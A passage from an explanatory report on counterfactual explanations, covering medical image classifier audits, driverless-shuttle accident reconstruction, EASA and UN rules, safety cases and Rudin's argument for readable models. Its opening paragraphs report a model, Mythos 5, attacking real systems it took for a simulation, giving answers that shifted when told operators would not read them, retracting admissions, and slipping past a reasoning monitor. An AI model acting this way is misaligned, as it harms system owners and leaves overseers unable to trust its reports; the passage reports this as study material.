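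Anthropic, by contrast, trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than edited reruns or readings of internal activity, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its own investigation is a good reason not to rely on a model's reasoning and answers alone. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have used a model's statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

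The edited transcripts show that those statements were unstable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Separate copies that saw each tool result without the rest of the task judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

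The accounts are still useful as a source of hypotheses. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't verify the written reasoning they analysed, but they would not have understood the incident without it. They used Mythos 5's statements about a simulated maintainer to choose which evidence to change. Accepting such a statement as the explanation without testing it in this way is dangerous. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident from September's investigation because the program accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

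## Can counterfactual images reveal faults in medical AI?

A doctor can't photograph the same mole again with paler pigment or less hair around it. To find out what a diagnostic classifier responds to, researchers instead redraw the picture with a generative model, a program that has learned from many real images to produce new ones like them. The model alters the original until the classifier's diagnosis changes, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. A doctor then compares the pictures and describes the difference in medical terms, such as a darker mole or fewer spots on the surrounding skin.

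Searching for the smallest change to a photograph that changes a classifier's decision mostly finds adversarial examples, whereas a generative model restricts the search to images that look real. The more common way to explain an image classifier is to highlight the pixels that influenced it most, but a highlighted patch over a mole doesn't show whether the mole's colour, texture or edge mattered.

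### The skin-cancer audit

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers on distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were smartphone apps for the general public. DeepDerm reproduced an academic classifier known for its "dermatologist-level" performance. ModelDerm 2018 was also academic, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. SIIM-ISIC was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a set of clinic photographs new to all of them.

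For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The training rewarded a generator for meeting three conditions:

- The classifier gives the altered image the requested score.
- A further network can't tell the altered image from a real one.
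- Running the altered image back through the generator, with the original score as the target, roughly restores the original.

The generator made two versions of each picture, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. The dermatologists compared these two with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the blur doesn't look like a reason for the diagnosis.

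DeGrave and colleagues also changed the test of realism. An earlier version of the technique compared each altered image only with real images that had a similar score, so a generator could do well on the test by adding any feature common in those images, even one the classifier ignored. The new version compares altered images with real images regardless of score.

Two dermatologists first discarded images with visible flaws. They then examined pairs made from 92 photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, in random order and without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had labelled malignant. They picked the image that looked more like melanoma and described how the two differed. For the first 100 pairs they used their own words, which the researchers grouped into a list of standard terms for the rest. These are some of the features that differed:

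| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists commonly use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | Toward melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually toward melanoma | Yes |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Away from melanoma for DeepDerm, toward it for Scanoma | No |
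| More prominent skin grooves | Away from melanoma for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually away from melanoma in dermoscopic images | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Toward melanoma in photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC | No |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's exception probably arose because its developers never trained it on dermoscopic images. The features of the surrounding skin are more worrying. In one case, Scanoma labelled a harmless lesion as melanoma, apparently in part because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

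Some of these features may carry real information. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, for example, can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Pinkness usually covered the whole image evenly, which suggests lighting or camera settings as the cause. Darker surrounding skin could reflect either skin tone or lighting, and the counterfactuals can't show which, because a generator may change both at once. SIIM-ISIC had learned only from images of light skin, so either possibility is a reason to test it on darker skin.

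Colour was the only feature the researchers could change without a generator, so they used a standard formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because it doesn't depend on a generator, but it covers only one feature in the table. No comparable tool could add an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the mole.

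The number of pairs in which a feature differed is also a poor measure of its effect on the classifier. A generator may tend to make changes that are easy to draw, and a dermatologist may overlook a faint change with a large effect. The audited versions are more than three years old, so the results are weak evidence about current products. Later work has mostly examined the method itself, often on chest X-rays.

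### Letters on an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained programs to detect COVID-19 on X-rays of patients with the disease from one collection and X-rays of patients without it from another. A program could then tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the collections, rather than by signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and measured their AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same collections, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other hospitals.

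They also trained a generator to make X-rays from each collection look like those from the other. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. This suggested that the classifier might rely on those letters, but didn't show that it did, because the generator had learned how the collections differed, not what the classifier responded to.

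To test the clue, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The positive image's score, in log odds, fell from 10.0 to 4.4, which divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by almost 300. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the score much less. The network still gave the image about a 99% probability of COVID-19, so the letter strongly affected the score without being a but-for cause of that diagnosis.

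Patients who are too ill to stand often have their chest X-ray taken from the front while they lie down, and others have it taken from behind. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built RadCF, a generator that can switch an image between these views, which cutting and pasting cannot do. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the view was linked to the disease to different degrees. Switching the view changed the diagnosis in 11% of cases when there was no artificial link and in 47% when the link was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, and would not have exposed their reliance on the view.

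The 11% may partly reflect errors by the generator. In a separate comparison, a checking classifier gave the same result for fluid after a change of view in only 73% of RadCF's images, although some of the mismatches could be the checker's own mistakes. The rise to 47% is more convincing because all ten classifiers were tested on the same kind of edit.

Counterfactual images can also provide some reassurance. *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) examines a classifier that detects the same condition in CT scans. When the bright region of fluid shrank in the altered scans, the classifier's score fell. This suggests that the classifier uses the fluid, but doesn't show that it ignores everything else.

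### What the generator adds

Suppose a researcher uses a generator to add pneumonia to an X-ray, and the generator also enlarges the heart. A classifier that then detects an enlarged heart is correct, but it will look as if it has mistaken pneumonia for heart disease.

This is a practical problem for RoentMod, a tool that edits chest X-rays according to a written request. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists read 800 of its images. The radiologists judged 93% of them realistic and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight diseases tested; the researchers dropped the other two. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases. It appeared in 92% of the images with added fluid inside the lungs, which is medically reasonable because a failing heart often causes that fluid.

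Cooke and colleagues used RoentMod to test four existing X-ray models and found that adding one disease to an image raised the predictions for others. With Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use the presence of any disease as a shortcut for predicting the rest. Unintended changes by the generator could explain part of the rise for an enlarged heart, but they are a much less plausible explanation for a rise in predicted hernias.

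They then trained a model on both real and edited X-rays and tested it on real ones. Testing on real X-rays gives evidence that doesn't depend on how the edited ones look. The model's AUC for detecting fluid inside the lungs was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a similar model trained only on real images from the same source. The gains were mostly smaller on data from other hospitals. The new model also tended to miss a disease when another was present, probably because each edited image contained exactly one added disease.

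Xing and colleagues use three automatic checks on a generator. If they request no change, the image should come back the same. If they change a feature and then change it back, they should recover the original. Separate classifiers should also detect the requested change and no other. These aims conflict. In a test of adding or removing fluid around the lungs, an older type of generator made the requested change in 99% of images but preserved the patient's apparent sex in only 77%. RadCF preserved it in 97% but made the requested change in only 66%.

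The classifiers used to check the edits can have their own shortcuts, so a good result doesn't prove that an edit is clean. Radiologists are a useful second check, but Cooke and colleagues point out that an edited X-ray may contain changes too subtle for a person to see.

### Auditing a classifier with a known answer

Researchers can also test an audit on a classifier whose target is already known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, using a generator with seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist for assessing moles.

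The settings were far from independent. Turning up pigmentation raised a separate program's reading of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its reading of a bluish-white veil by 7.2. Only four settings affected their own feature more than any other setting did. At first, about 80% of the images in one test had overall colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The researchers traced this to the random noise the generator starts from, and correcting the noise cut the share to 7–13%. Without that correction, an audit could have confused the generator's colour errors with the sensitivity to colour that DeGrave and colleagues found in real classifiers.

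Rahman and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect a single feature and checked whether the audit identified it. Their first attempt, a veil detector, failed. They had trained it on the images with the highest and lowest veil scores, but hardly any image had a veil, and the two groups differed much more in their blood vessels. The audit indicated that the detector responded mainly to vessels and pigmentation, which was probably true.

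The researchers next paired training images that differed in one feature and were similar in the other six. The audit then identified the right feature for all 16 new classifiers, which covered four features. It also succeeded with 12 more classifiers, which covered three of those features and used labels from a different program. A well-known method that looks for each feature in the classifier's internal activity succeeded with only 11 of the first 16. The researchers set the rules for these tests after the first failure but before running the tests.

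The audit also included 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, from which they could learn nothing real about melanoma. By the rule used for the other tests, four of these would have counted as detecting pigmentation. An effect in a classifier trained on real diagnoses therefore needs to be larger than the effects in these 18. The pigmentation setting met this standard on average. It raised the melanoma score of all 21 classifiers trained on two large image collections, and the average increase was about four times that in the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses.

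This result, from a different generator and different classifiers, agrees with the main finding of the 2023 audit. However, the researchers estimate that changes in overall colour contributed about as much to the effect as pigmentation did. Most of the variation in the scores remained unexplained. The images were only 128 pixels wide, and no dermatologist examined them.

### Changing a scan without a generator

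Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to explaining one black box with another. Their method uses the theory of actual causes instead:

1. It takes a brain scan that the classifier labels "no tumour" and finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour".
2. It uses ReX to find the pixels responsible for the "tumour" label in that second scan.
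3. It marks a small rectangle at the same place in the first scan and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, toward those of the responsible pixels.
4. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

The best version used sets of pixels that were both sufficient and necessary for the "tumour" label. It changed the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images, under fairly strict limits on how different the new image could be. Two generative methods usually needed much larger changes. One of them turned many patients' images into very similar pictures, which suggests that it had learned a standard way to trigger the label.

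This method removes the generator's biases, but the choice of similar scan, the rectangle's position and the collection of tumour scans still affect the result. A slightly brighter rectangle may also look nothing like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this, because a classifier that diagnoses a tumour from such a patch has a fault worth finding. But if no scanner would produce the patch, the result shows that someone can fool the classifier, not what the classifier uses in ordinary scans. A realistic counterfactual from a sound generator is better evidence about ordinary scans. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find their images useful.

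### Changing the picture and treating the patient

Lightening a mole in a photograph may change a model's diagnosis from melanoma to benign, but bleaching the mole itself would not cure the cancer, because the colour is a sign of the disease. Xing and colleagues make a similar distinction for age and sex. Their generator shows what an X-ray would look like if the patient were older, but a doctor could not change the patient's age.

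Confusing a change to an image with a change to a patient could be dangerous, as chest drains show. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so it often appears in X-rays of patients with that condition. In one set of X-rays examined in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), the probability of a collapsed lung predicted from the internal layers of the model MedCLIP was higher when a drain was visible, even among patients without a collapsed lung. Erasing the drain from the image might correctly lower such a model's score, but removing it from a patient who needs it could seriously harm them.

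Even when the question is only about the image, the researcher has to decide what else the generator may change. Patients with more fluid around their lungs are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down, which changes the view. A researcher testing whether a classifier responds to fluid should add fluid and keep the view fixed. The view should be allowed to change too if the goal is to show the X-ray that the hospital would probably have taken of a sicker patient. Xing and colleagues can produce both images, but the second requires a causal model of the hospital as well as the image. They assume that no hidden factor affects more than one of the model's variables, and they concede that this is probably false in real data. Neither image predicts what would happen if a doctor drained the fluid. Predicting that would require evidence about treated patients, such as a clinical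 trial.

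## What stands in the way of using them in safety-critical systems?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as an aircraft's controls or a program that advises doctors on when a patient can come off a ventilator. Engineers want explanations of such a system to help them find faults while they design and test it. Regulators want them to help decide whether the system is safe enough to approve. Operators, such as pilots and doctors, want them to help decide whether to accept what the system is doing at that moment. After an accident, investigators want them to help determine what caused it and how to prevent another.

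Counterfactuals suit engineers best, because engineers can run the system as often as they like and only need a lead worth checking. One such lead was doctors' discovery that skin-cancer classifiers responded to the skin around a mole. *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) gives two examples from a German credit model. One rejected applicant would have got the loan with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account. Another had asked for £836 and would have got the loan by asking for up to £663, or for between £883 and £1,285. Neither pattern makes sense as a lending policy, and the person who trained the model could easily have missed both. A medical program that recommended removing the ventilator whenever a blood test was missing would have the same kind of fault, with far worse consequences.

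The other three uses are harder because a regulator needs to know about all the conditions the system will meet, an operator may have only seconds to act, and an investigator usually can't repeat the accident.

### Rebuilding an accident

Suppose a driverless shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second hits a pedestrian. Its camera should detect a pedestrian from 24 metres away, its software should apply the brakes one second later, and the shuttle then needs 10 metres to stop. If everything works, the brakes come on with 14 metres left. The shuttle's record shows that they came on with only 9 metres left.

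Two histories fit this record. The camera may have detected the pedestrian at 19 metres, and the software then took its normal one second to respond. Or the camera may have detected her at 24 metres, and the software took 1.5 seconds. In the first history, a camera that met its specification would have prevented the accident. In the second, the camera did meet its specification, and only faster software would have helped. An investigator who knows only when the brakes came on can't tell which component to repair, however good the simulator is.

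EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, addresses this problem in its 2024 guidance on machine learning by asking developers to record enough data to reconstruct the exact order of an AI system's inputs and outputs before an accident. For the shuttle, investigators could run the recorded camera images through a copy of the software to find out when it detected the pedestrian. They would also need the original timings, because a delay caused by an overloaded processor might not reappear on their own computer. In aircraft, EASA expects the memory to survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. The developer must also supply the tools and documents needed to read the data.

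The United Nations has dealt with the same issue for cars. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposed amendment to the draft UN rules on automated driving that would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. At the shuttle's speed, the seven seconds before the event cover 70 metres of road, enough to establish when the camera detected the pedestrian but not to show that it had been slipping out of focus for a month.

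Even if the images show that the camera detected her at 19 metres, the conclusion that a better camera would have prevented the accident depends on the simulator. The conclusion is correct if the shuttle stops in 10 metres. On a wet road it might need 15, so even braking with 14 metres left would have been too late. The simulator reproduces the crash with either braking distance, so matching the accident is no evidence that it is right about the alternative. Investigators can measure the braking distance on the same road in the same weather, or repeat the simulation with every plausible braking distance and report whether the conclusion changes.

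### The dark coat

The camera detected the pedestrian late because she was wearing a dark coat. A search for the smallest change might find that with a slightly lighter coat, the camera would have detected her at 20 metres and the shuttle would have stopped just in time. It might also find that the shuttle would have stopped in time if it had been going 4% slower. Both statements are true, but the fault is that the camera can't reliably detect people in dark clothes at the distance the braking system depends on. Lowering the shuttle's speed by 4% would have prevented this accident but would prevent very few others.

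Part of the remedy is to decide in advance what the search may change, as Yaacov and colleagues did when they kept the obstacle that their simulated car hit. For the shuttle, an engineer could hold the pedestrian's clothes and position constant and allow changes only to the camera, the software and the speed limit. The other part is to test the suspected fault in many scenes. If the camera is at fault, the shuttle should also brake late for other people in dark clothes, and a better camera should fix most of those cases too.

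### When several safeguards fail

Suppose the shuttle also carried a human supervisor, who was looking away, and had a backup braking system, which managers had switched off because it kept stopping the shuttle for no reason. A better camera, an attentive supervisor or a working backup would each have prevented the accident. All three failures are therefore but-for causes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum. These scores are correct, but they don't help the company decide which failure to fix first. To decide, it would need to know how often each safeguard fails and how much it would cost to improve.

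The failures may also have a common cause. Pressure to keep to the timetable could explain both why the managers switched off the backup and why the supervisor was at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The crash studies can't represent this, because they assume that each obstacle can change without affecting the others. A model that included the timetable would need an equation for its effect on the managers' decisions, and no driving simulator contains one. Investigators have to estimate that effect from interviews, staff records and comparisons with other companies, which will give a much less certain answer than rerunning the software does.

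Better records also help here. EASA wants investigators to be able to identify when cooperation between the AI system and its user broke down, which may mean recording voices or taking images of the user's workstation. For systems that work closely with people, it also wants self-diagnosis that distinguishes between a function that has stopped, one that is giving inappropriate output, and one that could work but is receiving unreliable information. In the shuttle, such a diagnosis might have told the camera's failure apart from the software's.

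EASA points out that an official safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents, not to establish responsibility. Counterfactuals suit this aim well because an investigator can list every change that would have prevented the accident without ranking them by blame. Such a list is less useful to a court that has to divide the damages between the camera's manufacturer and the shuttle company.

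### One case and all the others

Even a perfect explanation of this accident would show little about how the shuttle behaves in snow. Sokol and Flach warn that counterfactuals are local (each holds for one case) and that people tend to generalise from them anyway.

Evidence about a system in general requires a different kind of test. To be 95% confident that the shuttle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations, its developer would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure, in a fair sample of the situations the shuttle will meet. A counterfactual search doesn't provide a fair sample, because it looks close to a case the developer already knows about. If a search of 400 scenes near one crash finds 40 more crashes, that doesn't mean the shuttle's failure rate is 10%. The search is still useful for finding failures that random testing might miss.

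A single case can still refute a general claim. If the developer claims that clothing never affects whether the shuttle stops in time, the dark coat disproves it. But failing to find a harmful change supports the claim only as far as the search could be trusted to find one, and the hardness results showed that an exact search can be far too slow for neural networks.

No test covers everything, so EASA also wants the system to monitor itself in use. It should detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions for which its developers guaranteed its performance, and indicate its confidence in its output. This protects against failures in snow if the developers never approved the shuttle for snow. It may not protect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, because pedestrians at dusk are well within the conditions for which developers would approve a shuttle.

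### Seconds to decide

When Yaacov and colleagues gave each search method 400 simulator runs, finding one counterfactual took between 7 and 34 minutes on average, depending on the track and the method. They mention that a person might use an explanation to intervene during a failure, but these methods are too slow for that, since the shuttle would have hit the pedestrian long before the search finished.

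Faster computers would solve only part of this problem, because the operator still has to read the explanation, understand it and act. EASA says that in a time-critical situation the user has "no need or benefit" from a real-time explanation, and it asks developers to plan when each explanation should come. Much of the explaining can happen during training, so that pilots already know how the system tends to behave and can work out the reason for an action themselves. The system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies and might startle them. Other explanations can wait until after the operation or until the user asks.

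In an emergency, an operator with five seconds is probably better off with a warning that the system is outside its tested conditions than with an account of why it is turning left. In experiments on insulin advice, people given explanations followed the system's advice more often even when it was wrong, which is another reason for caution. But some live supervision allows more time. A doctor deciding whether to take a patient off a ventilator may have an hour, and the hospital could compute the counterfactuals before she reaches the bed.

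### Explanations in a safety case

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of research on running machine-learning systems, reports that engineers commonly lay out such arguments in a diagram format called Goal Structuring Notation. A much simplified case for the ventilator program might look like this:

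- Main claim: the program is acceptably safe for advising on when to remove ventilators in this intensive care unit.
  - Its advice is accurate for patients like those in the unit. Evidence: results on past patients' records.
  - Its advice doesn't change for medically trivial reasons. Evidence: counterfactuals for many patients.
  - Doctors notice and overrule bad advice. Evidence: trials in which some of the advice is wrong.

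*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) explains why machine learning makes such cases hard to write. Engineers normally check software against a specification, but nobody can write down in advance exactly which patients are ready to breathe unaided, which is largely why a hospital would use machine learning for the task. Explanations can partly make up for the missing specification by giving experts something to judge the model by.

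Jia and colleagues use a neural network that advises on removing ventilators, and treat counterfactuals as evidence of its robustness. Suppose the network recommends keeping a patient on the ventilator but would have recommended removing it if her breathing rate had been 20.1 breaths per minute instead of 20. No doctor would consider that difference important, so the second claim in the list above is false. If the advice changes only when her breathing rate falls to 14, the claim passes the test for this patient. Jia and colleagues stress that one passing case is not enough, and that explainability by itself can't assure a system's safety. The network could give stable and medically sensible reasons and still be wrong about too many patients.

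Other researchers have tried to make explanations a standard part of this process. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for doing so in Britain's National Health Service. Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) bases the whole safety case on a causal model of safety. It divides the evidence into four categories so that engineers can see what each piece contributes to the argument.

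A safety case can also go out of date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a move toward continuous recertification, in which monitoring a system in use can trigger the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. Recertification matters more for counterfactuals than for most evidence, because retraining a model from different starting weights can invalidate half of them. The hospital could store the hypothetical patients from the original safety case and run them through every new version of the program, which would take almost no time. Checking the new version for other weaknesses would require a new search.

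### What current rules ask for

The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles rest on safety cases. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

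UN News (2026) adds that the simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. The requirements it describes do not include explanations of individual decisions, but they should make such explanations easier to produce. A crash investigator would have a record of the crash and a simulator already checked against reality, at least for ordinary conditions.

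Aviation rules are less advanced but cover explanation more fully. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded by September. It also reports that a second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA's concept papers are guidance. The 2024 paper separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need while using the system, and it requires developers to ensure that the explanations given to users are valid. Its examples of methods for explaining a single output of an image-processing network are local approximations, pictures of the network's internal activity and maps of the important pixels. The list does not include counterfactuals,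 though EASA calls it illustrative and expects it to change.

The latest version of the paper, which EASA released for comment in June 2026, also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. When nobody is on board to read an explanation, safety depends more on testing beforehand and investigation afterwards.

One of EASA's principles would suit explanation tools well. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggested that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output, but should need it if they rely on the output unchecked. Anyone can verify that a counterfactual changes the decision by running the system once, so a program that finds harmful changes could be quite unreliable and still be useful. A program that reports that no harmful change exists would need much closer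 examination, because nobody can check that claim with a single run.

### Defining when a system is explainable

EASA says that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". This requirement is sensible, but it gives engineers nothing definite to test. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) proposes definitions precise enough for a computer to check. They apply to what a system must let people know in every possible run, rather than to individual explanations.

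Their example is a simplified hiring system. In each round, a recruiter picks one of three jobs (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender. An applicant applies with a job and a gender at the same time, and gets an offer if both match. One requirement for this system is

□ (¬offer → ⋁<sub>α,β</sub> K((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

The box means "at every moment", K means "the applicant knows that", and the arrow with the diamond is a counterfactual in the style of David Lewis. ⋁ means that the rest of the formula must hold for at least one pair of attributes, α and β. In words, whenever the applicant gets no offer, she must know of some attributes with which she would have got one.

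Suppose a woman applies for the IT job in a round when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. If the system shows her the recruiter's choice afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If it doesn't, she can rule out only a woman in IT, because that choice would have got her an offer. Five of the six combinations remain, and no single application would have succeeded for all of them, so she knows only that she should have done something differently. Both systems make the same offers, but only the one that shows her the recruiter's choice meets the requirement.

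An engineer can't check this by looking at one run of the system, because what the applicant knows depends on every other run that would have looked the same to her. Computer scientists call this kind of property, which involves comparing several runs, a hyperproperty. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can always determine whether a system with a finite number of states meets such a requirement.

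This is the general kind of guarantee that individual counterfactuals can't provide, but the algorithm needs a complete model of the system, which nobody has for a large neural network that drives a car in traffic. Even with such a model, a guaranteed answer may take far too long to compute. The approach looks more practical for the simpler software around a network. An aircraft manufacturer might use it to prove that whenever the autopilot disconnects, the display shows the pilot enough to work out which reading would have kept the autopilot on.

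Meeting the requirement also doesn't make a system fair or safe. The hiring system would still meet it if the explanation were "You would have got the offer as a man." The applicant's chances are no better in the explainable version than in the other. A developer would have to state and prove separate requirements for fairness and safety.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Many of these difficulties arise because people cannot follow how the model reaches its decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes.

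Her argument is strongest for untested conditions. Anyone who reads our lender's rule, income plus four times savings, knows how it treats every possible applicant, including those who have never applied. Thousands of counterfactuals from a black box would not provide the same assurance. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out or get something wrong. Each counterfactual is exactly true of the model, but together they leave out almost all of its behavior, and in a safety-critical system the missing part may include the condition that kills someone.

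Rudin argues that for data in tables, with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a black box. This challenges the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, so there is a fair chance that at least one is readable. On this view, a developer who wants to use a black box where lives are at stake should first have to show that no readable model is good enough.

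To make that comparison fairly, the developer would have to include strong readable models. Suppose a neural network gives better advice on taking patients off ventilators than logistic regression, a standard readable method that adds up weighted factors. If fewer patients come off a ventilator too early as a result, giving up the network would be hard to justify. But logistic regression is one of the simplest methods available, so the comparison wouldn't show that the network also outperforms better readable models.

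Counterfactuals are still useful when a model is readable. The credit models with the strange rules about savings and loan amounts were decision trees, which are usually considered readable. In all but the smallest trees, a person can follow each branch and still overlook that asking for more money sometimes turns a refusal into an approval. A program that lists the counterfactuals makes this obvious. Sokol and Flach could generate every counterfactual for a given applicant because they had access to the trees, so readability also removes doubt about whether a search has missed any.

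Rudin's position is harder to apply to perception. The shuttle's camera supplies millions of pixel values, none of which means anything by itself, and nobody has written a short rule that recognises a pedestrian from them. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that explain a label by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images. These improve on a plain black box, but a person still can't tell why the network scores two patches as similar. For now, developers of driverless vehicles can follow her advice for the software that decides when to brake, but only partly for the software that interprets the camera's images.

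Another difficulty is that third parties often supply the black-box parts of an autonomous system, as Yaacov and colleagues note. A shuttle company may have a camera module that it can test but not open, and may have had no say in how the supplier trained it. Rudin could reasonably reply that companies should refuse to buy such modules and regulators should refuse to approve them. But that would take years, and in the meantime the company has to test the modules it already has.

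Her advice also comes too late for an accident investigator, who has to explain the system that crashed, whatever its developers should have built. Similarly, researchers investigating incidents involving language-model agents have had to recreate the incidents and change one thing at a time. Her advice still matters afterwards, when a regulator decides what to allow back on the road. If investigators can't establish why the shuttle's software braked late because nobody can read it, the regulator has a good reason to keep the other shuttles off the road until the company can show that a different design, or at least a separate braking system that people can read, would have stopped in time.
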